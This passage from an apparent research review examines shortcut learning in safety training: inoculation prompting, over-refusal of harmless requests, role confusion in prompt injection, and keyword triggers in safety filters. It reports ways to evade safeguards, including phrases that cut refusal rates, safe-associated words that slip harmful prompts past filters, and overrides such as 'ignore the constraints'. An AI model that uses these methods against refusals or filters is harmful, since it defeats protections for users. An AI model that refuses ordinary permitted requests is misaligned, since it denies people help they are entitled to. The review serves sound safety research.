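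The researchers concluded that OLMo-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o both rely on sentence patterns. They took the flat results of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick as a sign that it had memorised the items. This explanation fits only the inference task, because on the sentiment task the model's accuracy with antonyms fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the toy data. The researchers define an unfamiliar template as one on which the model has already failed, so a lower score on a version with synonyms partly follows from the definition, whatever caused the failure. OLMo-2-7B also did poorly with antonyms on familiar templates, which by the study's own scheme suggests that it relies on familiar words at least as much as on sentence patterns. OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models that the researchers could confirm was trained on these data, so they call their results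 on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

The safety case study has a similar gap. Shaib and colleagues took phrases from a part of the training data that contained no refusals and added them to 1,000 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the refusal rate of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct fell from 40% to 2.5%. When they replaced words in the same phrase with synonyms but kept the sentence pattern, the rate was 36%, so the exact wording evidently mattered more than the pattern. The case study therefore shows that harmless surface text can suppress refusals, but not that sentence structure is the cause.

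### Inoculation prompting

The experiments so far planted a correlation to see whether models would learn it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model only one of two traits that always occurred together in its training data. They rewrote all the answers to a set of short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on this data, learned both traits and also showed them in ordinary conversation.

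The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed it for the test. The model now replied in English, though often in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect. They also tried a training set in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half had the Spanish prompt, the model learned to reply in French.

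Tan and colleagues took this to show that a developer can choose which of two entangled traits a model will generalise. They argue that fine-tuning changes the weights more when the model gave the training answer a low probability, because the loss is then higher. If the prompt asks for Spanish, Spanish is already likely, so training does little to make the model speak it everywhere. The capitals are still unlikely, so the model learns to use them generally.

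Two checks support this. In the first, a prompt with similar wording that did not mention the unwanted trait failed to suppress it. In the second, the researchers taught a model an invented fact, such as that a character called Alice writes in capitals. An inoculation prompt that depended on the fact worked only after this training.

The same method also worked on problems closer to safety. It reduced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, and it weakened backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Anthropic's fellows programme applied it to models that learn to cheat on programming tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun using it in training its Claude models.

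### The change of prompt as a confound

An inoculated model is always trained with one prompt and tested with another, and that change could itself produce the result. Riché and Warncke (2026), two co-authors of the original study, raised this objection in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If a model learns to speak Spanish when a particular prompt is present, it will stop when the tester removes that prompt. Any fixed prompt could have this effect, whatever its meaning, and it could hide the wanted trait as well. They call this conditionalization, meaning that the training prompt has become a trigger.

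The researchers rebuilt seven setups from two earlier studies of inoculation and added control prompts, including irrelevant facts about topics such as honey. In five of the setups, an irrelevant prompt also suppressed some trait to a moderate or strong degree, and one setup was inconclusive. In the Spanish and capitals setup, irrelevant prompts suppressed nothing, which counts against the objection. However, the fixed inoculation prompt in that setup weakened the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. When the researchers replaced it with many paraphrases, so that no single wording appeared throughout the training data, the wanted trait recovered, but the unwanted one also partly returned.

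Riché and Warncke found another confound, which arises when prompts ask for exactly what the training answers contain. With such a prompt, the loss starts near its minimum, so the model learns almost nothing. It will then appear free of the unwanted trait, just as it would without this training.

Riché and Warncke think inoculation mostly works as described where it works well, but that the change of prompt inflates the measured effect by an amount that varies between setups. Their evidence is limited because each data point comes from a single training run. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* offers a more direct check, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. It reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and that prompts describing the trait did better than placebo prompts. Some protection remained even when the test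 included the training prompt, which a change of prompt cannot explain.

There is less support for the claim that inoculation removes a trait. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of these models rarely or never said they were Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the training prompt was restored, the inoculated models said they were Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so a prompt that shared wording with the training prompt could trigger the behaviour even when it meant the opposite.

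*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied two behaviours in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It found that a prompt's power to bring back the behaviour correlated more with whether it produced internal activity like that of the training prompt than with how similar the two texts were. This suggests, but does not prove, that testers cannot list the dangerous prompts by looking for similar text.

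The problem is smaller when training more closely resembles actual practice. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers to trivia questions that it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Including written-out reasoning in the training data also helped. These conditions are closer to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which may partly explain why the company saw better results.

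In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the inoculation prompt with a small, removable set of extra weights that already produces the unwanted trait. In tests for unexpected triggers, the basic version of this method left fewer and weaker triggers than a prompt did. In a wider comparison across nine setups, the method also did better at keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones, but the error margins were too wide to show by how much. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, which is to give examples without the unwanted trait a variety of other prompts, including some that negate the inoculation prompt. This adds some of the missing crossed cases, in which similar wording occurs without the trait.

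Suppressing a trait also doesn't teach a model the intended concept. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a benchmark built to rule out shortcuts to test models that had learned to agree with users' false claims about arithmetic. Inoculation prompting rarely led these models to give the right answer instead.

### What control of the data buys

Researchers who plant a correlation in the training data can vary its strength and see whether the model's reliance on it changes accordingly. No audit of a finished model can establish a cause so directly. Artificial data are also easy to reuse, which allowed Riché and Warncke to rebuild earlier experiments, including some they had worked on themselves, with a fact about honey in place of the inoculation prompt. But their objection concerned the difference between the prompts used in training and in the test, which the training data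 do not determine.

Researchers also have full control over training data only when they work with small models. Jain and colleagues could write all the training data for their three-million-parameter model. Shaib and colleagues added their 21,606 statements after the OLMo-2 models had already trained on about three trillion tokens. Anyone who fine-tunes a pretrained model, for instance to tell system instructions from user text, similarly lacks control over its earlier training. The counting experiments suggest that earlier training matters a great deal, because a modest amount of earlier practice determined whether a model took the shortcut. A pretrained model may also have learned shortcuts that the researchers did not plant.

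Researchers also cannot learn from artificial data which correlations real safety training data contain, or how strong they are. A planted correlation is usually the only one of its kind and often holds without exception, while real training data contain many partial correlations that may reinforce or cancel one another. To connect a toy result to a deployed model, researchers would need to test the model with matched pairs and also find the same correlation in its training data. Outsiders can rarely search those data because developers seldom publish their safety training data.

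## Controlled fine-tuning on telling system instructions from user text

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The developer's standing instructions, called the system message, usually come before the user's text. Marker tokens, or delimiters, show where each message begins and identify its role. The instruction hierarchy works only if the model bases an instruction's authority on that role. But system messages also tend to sound like task descriptions, so a model could rely on that wording, or on the message's position, and ignore the markers.

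In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested which of these features a fine-tuned model uses. They built their own fine-tuning data, then changed one feature of the prompt at a time.

### Two explanations for the same score

Earlier fine-tuning methods had made models good at resisting prompt injection, and Wang and colleagues considered two hypotheses about why: the model might distinguish messages by role and respond accordingly, or it might respond in a fixed way to suspicious patterns in any role. The usual evaluations cannot separate the two because hostile instructions appear only in the user message, in both training and testing. Testers do use attacks that the model has not seen, but success on those may show only that it recognises hostile wording in new forms. The evaluations lack cases where suspicious wording appears in a system message.

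The researchers first tested that case on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote 50 samples across ten fields, such as finance, law and health care. In each, the system message described a bot and told it to refuse certain requests with an exact sentence, and the user then made such a request. For example, one bot gave general financial tips, and its user asked whether to put $10,000 into Tesla or cryptocurrency. The researchers then added an override, a sentence telling the model to ignore the constraints and give the user what they asked for. They placed it either before the request in the user message or at the end of the system message. They compared the original model with a copy fine-tuned on instruction-hierarchy data, sampling ten answers per prompt.

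| | Override in the user message | Override in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if the model goes by role | Refuses | Complies |
| Expected if the model goes by suspicious wording | Refuses | Refuses |
| GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning | Refused 100% | Refused 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | Refused 99.8% | Refused 99.2% |

Fine-tuning shrank the difference between the two placements from 26 percentage points to 0.6. Wang and colleagues concluded that such training may teach a model to react to a pattern regardless of its source, rather than improve role separation.

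Whether the change was for the worse depends on what the model should do with an override in the system message. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public description of how its models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority and lets higher levels override lower ones. That settles what the model should do when the override is in the user message, but when it is in the system message, both instructions come from the developer. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, explicit instructions then outrank implicit ones, and later ones outrank earlier ones. By that rule, the model should have complied every time, so the original GPT-3.5 was wrong in 74% of its answers and fine-tuning made it worse. But the rule is newer than GPT-3.5, and a developer who writes both sentences in one message has given contradictory orders. Some refusals may also have come from the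 model's general caution about personal advice on money or health.

GPT-3.5's 74% refusal rate may not reflect any judgement about authority, since a general preference for the first line could produce a similar rate. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models mutually exclusive instructions. When two of these appeared in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one.

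The experiment shows that training nearly erased a difference between the two placements, but not which rule the fine-tuned model learned. The model may have learned to distrust sentences like "ignore the constraints", but it may equally have learned to stick to the first instruction or to refuse more readily in general. A tester could tell these apart by adding an ordinary-sounding permission to the system message, such as a note that the user is a licensed adviser, and by including requests that the bot ought to answer.

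### Harmless training, hostile tests

For their main study, Wang and colleagues chose a setting with a clearer right answer, in which system text always counted as instructions and user text as data to process. They left out prompts in which users may also give instructions, because a failure there could mean either that the model had misjudged the role or that it had not noticed the conflict.

The researchers had GPT-4 write user inputs that could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user text is "What if humans could live forever?" The desired answer is "Hypothetical". To collect such answers, they told Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat the user text as data. This gave about 2,300 examples with 50 system instructions. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on these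 examples and later checked the findings on Google's Gemma-2-9b. Gemma's prompt format had no system role, so they added one. None of the examples contained an attack, so the fine-tuning could not teach either model what attacks look like.

The test used a different kind of task. The system message told the model to act as a password manager and grant access only for the correct password, and the user text contained attacks meant to get around this. The attacks came from public online games. Three sets were designed to extract the system message, and one to make the model output "Access Granted". The table gives the share of attacks that Llama resisted. The last row is from a second round of training, described below.

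| Stage of training | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust Extraction | TensorTrust Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| After the harmless examples | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| After adding swapped examples | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

The middle row shows that the model improved on all four sets, although its fine-tuning data contained no hostile wording to memorise. This seems to support the first hypothesis, but it rules out only one possible trigger. The researchers then read through simple attacks that had succeeded.

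### Swapping the roles

In one of these, the system message told the model to look for a certain phrase and to reply only "Access Granted" or "Access Denied". The user text asked the model to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted" and repeat it if it was correct, and the model repeated it. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the training data's system messages, and the researchers suspected that the model treated familiar kinds of tasks as instructions wherever they appeared.

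To find out, they swapped only the contents of the system and user messages in their validation prompts. In the example above, the question about living forever becomes the system message and the classification task becomes the user text. A model that relies on role should answer differently after the swap, for instance by ignoring the user text. The answers stayed largely the same, so the model had learned to respond to the type of task.

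The swapped prompt contains the same words as the original, so neither vocabulary nor length can explain the result. However, the right answer is less obvious. In ordinary chat, a user may well ask the model to classify something the developer supplied, and "Hypothetical" would then be a good reply. It is an error only under the rule that user text is always data, and the training examples never showed that rule with the contents reversed. They were equally consistent with "obey the system message" and "obey whatever looks like a task". The swap shows which of the two the model learned, but it is weaker evidence that the model failed to learn something its training made clear. Wang and colleagues also describe the outcome without giving a rate.

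To fill the empty cell, they added swapped examples to the training data, with desired answers that ignored the user text. The scores rose to those in the last row of the table, with the largest gain on the two TensorTrust sets, where the first round had helped least. Longer training does not explain the higher scores. With two examples per step, one pass through the original data took Llama about 1,150 steps, but its validation loss on the enlarged set levelled off after 500.

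### Distance from the start

The retrained model still relied on a shortcut. In both the training data and the attack tests, the system message contained only the key instruction, but developers often begin with general remarks or background. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" and "Safeguard truth and accuracy". These sentences made the model far more vulnerable to the Gandalf Summarization attacks when placed before the key instruction, but did much less harm when placed after it. The order should have made little difference if the model treated all system text as instructions.

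The researchers also built an attack whose success they could measure from a single token. The system message told the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the user text contained a password, and the user text tried to make the reply begin with some other word. The researchers could then compare the scores the model assigned to the three words before choosing one. Without inserted sentences, the model withstood every attack. The first insertions brought the share it withstood below 50%, and further ones lowered it gradually.

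Inserted sentences add meaning as well as distance, so two further tests varied only the distance. In one, the researchers inserted "empty" tokens, such as line breaks. In the other, they left the text unchanged but raised the key instruction's position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence, as if the instruction stood further from the start. In both tests, as the distance grew, the model gradually stopped treating the key instruction as an instruction.

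Shifting the numbers gives the cleaner comparison because it leaves the words of the prompt unchanged. But it also creates a jump in the numbering that the model had not seen in training, which might have disrupted its handling of the task in general. Line breaks had the same effect without interrupting the numbering, so this explanation is less likely. Applying the same shift to honest password attempts would test the explanation directly.

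Wang and colleagues' interpretation is that the model gave special authority to the tokens nearest the start and treated everything after them as equal in rank. When the prompt opened with general remarks, the model obeyed those, but they said nothing about passwords. The key instruction and the attack then competed on equal terms. The swapped examples had made task type useless as a guide, but in every training example the real instruction still came first. (Defences trained specifically against prompt injection show a position bias as well.)

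### Patching the data or marking the role

The researchers also used extra data to reduce this shortcut, the model's reliance on position. They added training examples with uninformative text before the key instruction. However, they object to fixing shortcuts one at a time, because any training set is likely to contain more of them and each fix only reveals the next.

Wang and colleagues guess that the problem comes from the prompt format. Only the relative order of the messages and the delimiters reliably mark the role. Pretraining data contain little text with such delimiters, but pretrained models are very good at picking out the first tokens of a sequence. The evidence that shortcuts would need patching indefinitely is thin, because it consists of two shortcuts that both shrank after a targeted repair. Training on a broad enough range of conflicting instructions might leave few shortcuts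 that matter, and reinforcement learning on datasets such as IH-Challenge is one attempt to do this.

The researchers' own remedy strengthens the role signal itself by leaving a gap in position numbers between the system and user text. If the last system token has position k, the first user token would normally have position k + 1. They gave it k + 1 + d instead and numbered the rest of the user text from there, which preserved the order within each message. They chose d by validation loss, which gave 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that also trained the delimiter representations. The table shows the share of attacks withstood after training on the original harmless examples, without the swapped ones.

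| Attack set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, delimiters | Llama, gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, delimiters | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most on TensorTrust Extraction but lowered Llama's score on Gandalf Summarization by five points. It did no better against the task-type shortcut than swapped examples, the patch it was meant to replace. Llama scored 62% and 37% on the two TensorTrust sets with the gap, compared with 96% and 72% with swapped examples. The gap helped more with the second shortcut. With swapped examples in the training data and general sentences inserted at the start of the prompt, models with a gap outperformed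 the alternatives on every attack set. The gap barely reduced ordinary performance. Llama judged honest password attempts correctly 96% or 97% of the time with a gap and 98% without, and Gemma made no errors either way.

A jump in position numbers is a surface feature, and a model can respond to it without having learned what authority is. But the software sets the jump according to the true role, and no user can type a position number. The jump therefore matches the intended concept in use as well as in training, which the word "confidential" in the office example was not guaranteed to do. Very long system messages might still cause problems, because their later tokens would have position numbers that only user text had during fine-tuning.

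In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) marked every token as either instruction or data. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They rotated the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, then fine-tuned several models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples without attacks. Their main measure places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and a model scores well only if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. A model that ignored the instruction in both places, as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did with its override, would score badly.

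On this measure, the rotation beat ordinary fine-tuning with delimiters by 12 to 44 percentage points. An earlier method, which added a learned offset to the embeddings of data, brought no consistent gain. When the researchers removed the rotation from instructions hidden in the data, so that they were embedded like real instructions, the model followed them almost twice as often, which is direct evidence that it uses the rotation to tell data from instructions. Resistance to attacks improved less evenly. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of instructions hidden in text, but did not change on one of the four sets of direct attacks by users.

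### Newer and larger models

Wang and colleagues worked with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters and a few thousand examples, far less than a leading developer would use. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight open models as released and added a control that the GPT-3.5 experiment lacked. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as answering in the data format JSON and answering in plain prose. Each pair appeared once with the first demand in the system message and the second in the user message, and once with both in the user message. The difference in how often the models followed the first demand measures the effect of the system role.

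Google's Gemma-4-31B followed a demand more often when it came in the system message than in a user message, by 45 percentage points, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so by 20. Two Llama models followed the system demand *less* often, by 29 and 26 points. Within the Gemma-4 family, the effect rose with size, from −3 points in the smallest model to +19 and +45 in the larger ones. Not all models, therefore, show the insensitivity to role that Wang and colleagues describe, and their main test model may have been an unfavourable choice. A close relative of that model, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. All the demands concerned format, wording or style, so a model might weigh roles differently when safety is at stake.

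Position also matters in newer models, but not always in the same direction. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, when conflicting lines were in separate messages, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models mostly followed the later one. When a developer's policy at the start conflicted with later lines, those models followed the policy only 6% to 17% of the time, compared with 63% and 76% for the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained on the hierarchy. Giving authority to whatever comes first is therefore more characteristic of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models than of language models in general.

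In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model obeyed an opening policy 6 to 49 points less often when the policy was in the real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The tool descriptions are also in the system message, and their position relative to the policy may explain part of the gap. Written-out reasoning helped when the prompt stated the ranks explicitly. With it, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the stated ranking in 95% of the replies that picked a side, compared with 76% without it.

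In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models internally attribute text to a source by how it sounds rather than by its label, and that the degree of this confusion predicts failure before the model writes anything. They also tested Wang and colleagues' account of position on gpt-oss-20b, using probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity). They removed all role markers from conversations, scrambled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system message about 100 tokens in. The probes rated unmarked text at the start as almost certainly system text, but gave the real system message about a 5% probability of being system text. On 160 conflicts between system and user, the probes' readings predicted which instruction the model followed moderately well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared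 with 0.59 for prompt length.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured a 20-point effect of the system role in gpt-oss-20b, the model that Ye and colleagues probed. Laddha and colleagues found that the gpt-oss models followed a policy sent last in 88% of conflicts when it had its real role, and in 54% to 63% when it was labelled as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that swapping the role markers leaves behaviour unchanged because models never detect the swap, which is too strong even for gpt-oss-20b. Their scrambled conversations, which had no markers, may have made the model rely on position more than usual. They left open whether their result holds for other models.

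There is also evidence that models represent the intended use of a text. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command after "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note", with or without quotation marks. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished instructions from data with scores of about 0.92 on the same scale, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training the probes. A classifier given only length, punctuation and similar features scored 0.51. Both versions were in the user message, so the models drew the distinction from the surrounding words rather than from a role marker.

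A probe can detect a distinction that doesn't control the model's behavior. When system and user instructions conflicted in Llama-3.1-8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the direction of internal activity that best separated cases where the model followed the system message from cases where it followed the user. Steering the model along that direction raised obedience to the system message only from 13% to 16%, while steering along another direction, which separated the cases less well, raised it to 53%.

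None of these controlled comparisons includes the leading companies' closed models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) did test such models, and found that they followed the system message over the user's conflicting request in 88.7% of cases on average, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3%. Recognition of hostile wording cannot easily explain all of this, because some of the user requests look innocent. One is for "a couple of examples" when the system message has forbidden the word "example". But the conflicting request is always in the user message, so a model that obeyed whichever instruction came first would also score well. Testers could detect such a model by running a second version of each scenario, with the two instructions either swapped between the system and user messages or both placed in the user message. They would not need access to the model's weights.

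## Tests that change one surface feature of a harmless request

Testers can show that a finished model relies on a trigger without giving it conflicting instructions. They give it pairs of harmless requests that differ in one surface feature and count the refusals, each of which is a mistake.

*XSTest* (2023), an early collection of suitable requests, contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. Several leading models of the time wrongly refused many of them. The paper attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases. To confirm this for the balloon question, a tester would also need to ask it with "inflate" in place of "blow up".

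### A second question in the same prompt

In their study of prompt-injection defences, Li and colleagues tried to vary position, wording and topic separately. They tested two defences that fine-tune the model itself, StruQ and SecAlign, on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. StruQ divides the prompt into an instruction field and a data field and trains the model to prioritise the instructions. SecAlign builds on this by training on pairs of desirable and undesirable answers.

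The position hypothesis was that a defended model refuses a harmless task more often when the task comes later in the prompt, because attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt. Each test prompt contained two unrelated exam questions and asked for both answers. The questions came from MMLU (1,204 questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (100 graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems). The table gives the share of questions refused.

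| Model and defence | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, none | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6% | 90% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral, none | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

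The most striking figure, 90% for Llama-3 with StruQ, is also one of the hardest to interpret, because the Llama prompts put the second question in the field that StruQ reserves for data. StruQ trains the model not to follow instructions in that field, so leaving the question unanswered is close to what its designers wanted, although the system message asked for both answers. The Mistral prompts are better evidence for a position effect, because they put both questions in the same instruction and the effect was about as large.

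Li and colleagues counted any output without an extractable valid answer as a refusal, even an empty one, so a model that answered one question and stopped had "refused" the other. Llama-3 with StruQ wrote much shorter outputs than the original model. A tendency to stop early would explain this as well as a tendency to reject text that appears late in the input. Asking for the second answer first would help distinguish the two explanations.

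The results for the undefended models are also uncertain, because the paper's appendix indicates that those models received each question in a separate prompt. A further test partly addresses this by putting five MMLU questions in each prompt. The undefended Mistral model kept answering at every position, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

The AIME results add almost no evidence. Neither model solved any of the problems before a defence was applied, so accuracy could not fall. The 30 problems make only 15 pairs, so when Llama-3's refusals of second problems rose from 6.7% to 13.3% under StruQ, it refused only one more problem.

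### Words and topics

The second hypothesis concerned words common in attacks, such as "sudo". Li and colleagues state that the random technical terms they used as a control did not raise refusals, but they give no figures. Their main results compare nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts with a different set of 113 harmless prompts that each contain three trigger words.

The language models read that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts, then answered yes or no to whether each one was an injection, without carrying out the request. The test therefore measures suspicion more than refusal. The effects were modest. Of the 113 prompts with trigger words, the undefended Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For Mistral, the counts were 3, 17 and 0, in the same order.

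Li and colleagues summarise the result as a rise of 40 to 50 percentage points from a single trigger word, in both fine-tuned models and filters. Only two of the five separate filters they tested, ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard, rose that much, and the prompts contained three such words. The ordinary prompts and the trigger prompts also differ in more than the trigger words. The researchers ran a cleaner comparison as well, by deleting the trigger words from the same 113 prompts. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each filter rejected.

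| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Deleting the words undid about three quarters of the rise for ProtectAIv2 but less than a quarter for LakeraGuard, so most of LakeraGuard's rise came from something else in those prompts. Deepset rejected nearly everything with or without the words. Deletion can leave a broken sentence, so figures for the random terms would have been useful.

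The hypothesis about topic was that a defended model does worse on harmless tasks from subjects its defence training did not cover. The planned test would have compared familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, but Li and colleagues did not separate the two and instead reported average accuracy on the three exam benchmarks. For Llama-3, average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. For Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign.

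Of the three hypotheses, topic has the least support. The test had no familiar topic for comparison, so the drop could reflect general damage from fine-tuning. It may also be the position effect again, since three of the four averages for defended models match those from the two-question test. On first questions alone, Llama-3's MMLU accuracy fell only from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign. The AIME score, which was always zero, also makes up one third of every average.

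### Keywords in safety filters

To look for triggers systematically, a tester can start from a filter's training data. Tasawong and colleagues scored each word w in those data by its association with a label y, either safe or harmful:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ).

A word has high local mutual information with a label when it is common and makes the label more likely. In the training data of WildGuard, a filter with 7 billion parameters, the five items most associated with "safe" by this measure were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Most harmless prompts in the data were questions, while most harmful ones were commands that began with words like "Write" or "Create".

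The researchers then drew 1 to 100 words at random from those most associated with "harmful" and combined them into nonsense such as "controversial target from against". WildGuard and a second filter, NemoGuard, generally rejected prompts more often when they contained more of these words. The filters rejected control strings of random words less often, so nonsense alone does not explain the result.

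The opposite test appended words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard let through as many as 135 of them, compared with about 40 at its usual miss rate on that benchmark. WildGuard let through no more than 20.

These filters do more than count keywords. Safe-associated words make up 36% of XSTest's harmful prompts and only 29% of its harmless ones, yet WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts. WildGuard was right in 98.4% of its rejections on XSTest but in only 39.9% on OR-Bench, a larger collection that combines harmless prompts that look harmful with some harmful ones. Tasawong and colleagues link this gap to vocabulary, because the share of safe-associated words in XSTest's harmless prompts is close to the 33% in training, while the share in OR-Bench's is only 15%. However, the share of correct rejections also depends on how many harmless prompts a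 benchmark contains.

To try to correct the filter without retraining it, the researchers shuffled the words of each prompt, which keeps the keywords but breaks up the sentence. They ran the filter on the shuffled prompt and subtracted part of that score from the original prompt's score. When they corrected fully for harmful-associated words, the share of correct rejections rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words had the reverse effect. Keywords had been helping the filter as well as misleading it, and subtracting their effect did not make it better at identifying intent.

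### What is left when the harm is removed

Xue and colleagues produced the cleaned requests described earlier by asking GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request using only those events. A request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet "legally and securely". They then gave each rewritten request to GPT-4o and started again if it did not agree to help.

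With no harmless examples in its safety training, the model refused every cleaned request, compared with the 71% reported earlier. The researchers also found that when Llama-2 refused an ordinary harmless request, its internal activity was closer to its activity on the cleaned requests than when it answered one.

This suggests that training the model to answer the cleaned requests could be a simple remedy. In the office example, this means adding the stamped public items. Xue and colleagues used 248 cleaned requests in place of about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The table shows the results for a version of Llama-3 from which earlier developers had removed most refusals.

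| Harmless training data | Grade-school maths refused | General dialogue requests refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful SorryBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0% | 5% | 17% | 86% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 96% | 57% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 cleaned requests | 1% | 21% | 59% | 8% |

A few matched examples reduced over-refusal far more than many unrelated ones did, but with some loss of safety. The examples' similarity to the harmful requests seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the cleaned requests with loose paraphrases, refusals of general dialogue requests rose back to 60%, and the share of harmful requests answered fell to 4%.

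The comparison probably overstates how well the remedy works. A model that refuses 96% of grade-school maths problems is close to refusing everything, so it is hardly reacting to wording borrowed from harmful requests. Almost any sensible change to its training would help. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss evasive answers.

*Safety Mirage* reports that accidental links between wording and refusal also cause over-refusal in models that process images and text. Fine-tuning on the dataset *FalseReject* (2025) substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without compromising overall safety. IH-Challenge includes tasks to counter over-refusal.

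### Reasons without refusals

The training answers are repetitive too, so the trigger may not come only from the requests. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a measure of variety in adjacent word pairs was 0.048 for safety data and 0.205 for general instruction data.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether this repetition causes over-refusal. A typical answer to a harmful request opens with a stock refusal, then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim had a larger model rewrite 256 such answers in several ways, mixed each version with the same 1,024 general examples, and fine-tuned pretrained models with no earlier instruction training. The table shows how often the resulting versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmless requests that look harmful (from XSTest and a similar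 set, OKTest) and with harmful ones (from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

| Answers to harmful requests in training | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal in 15 varied wordings and reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
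| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

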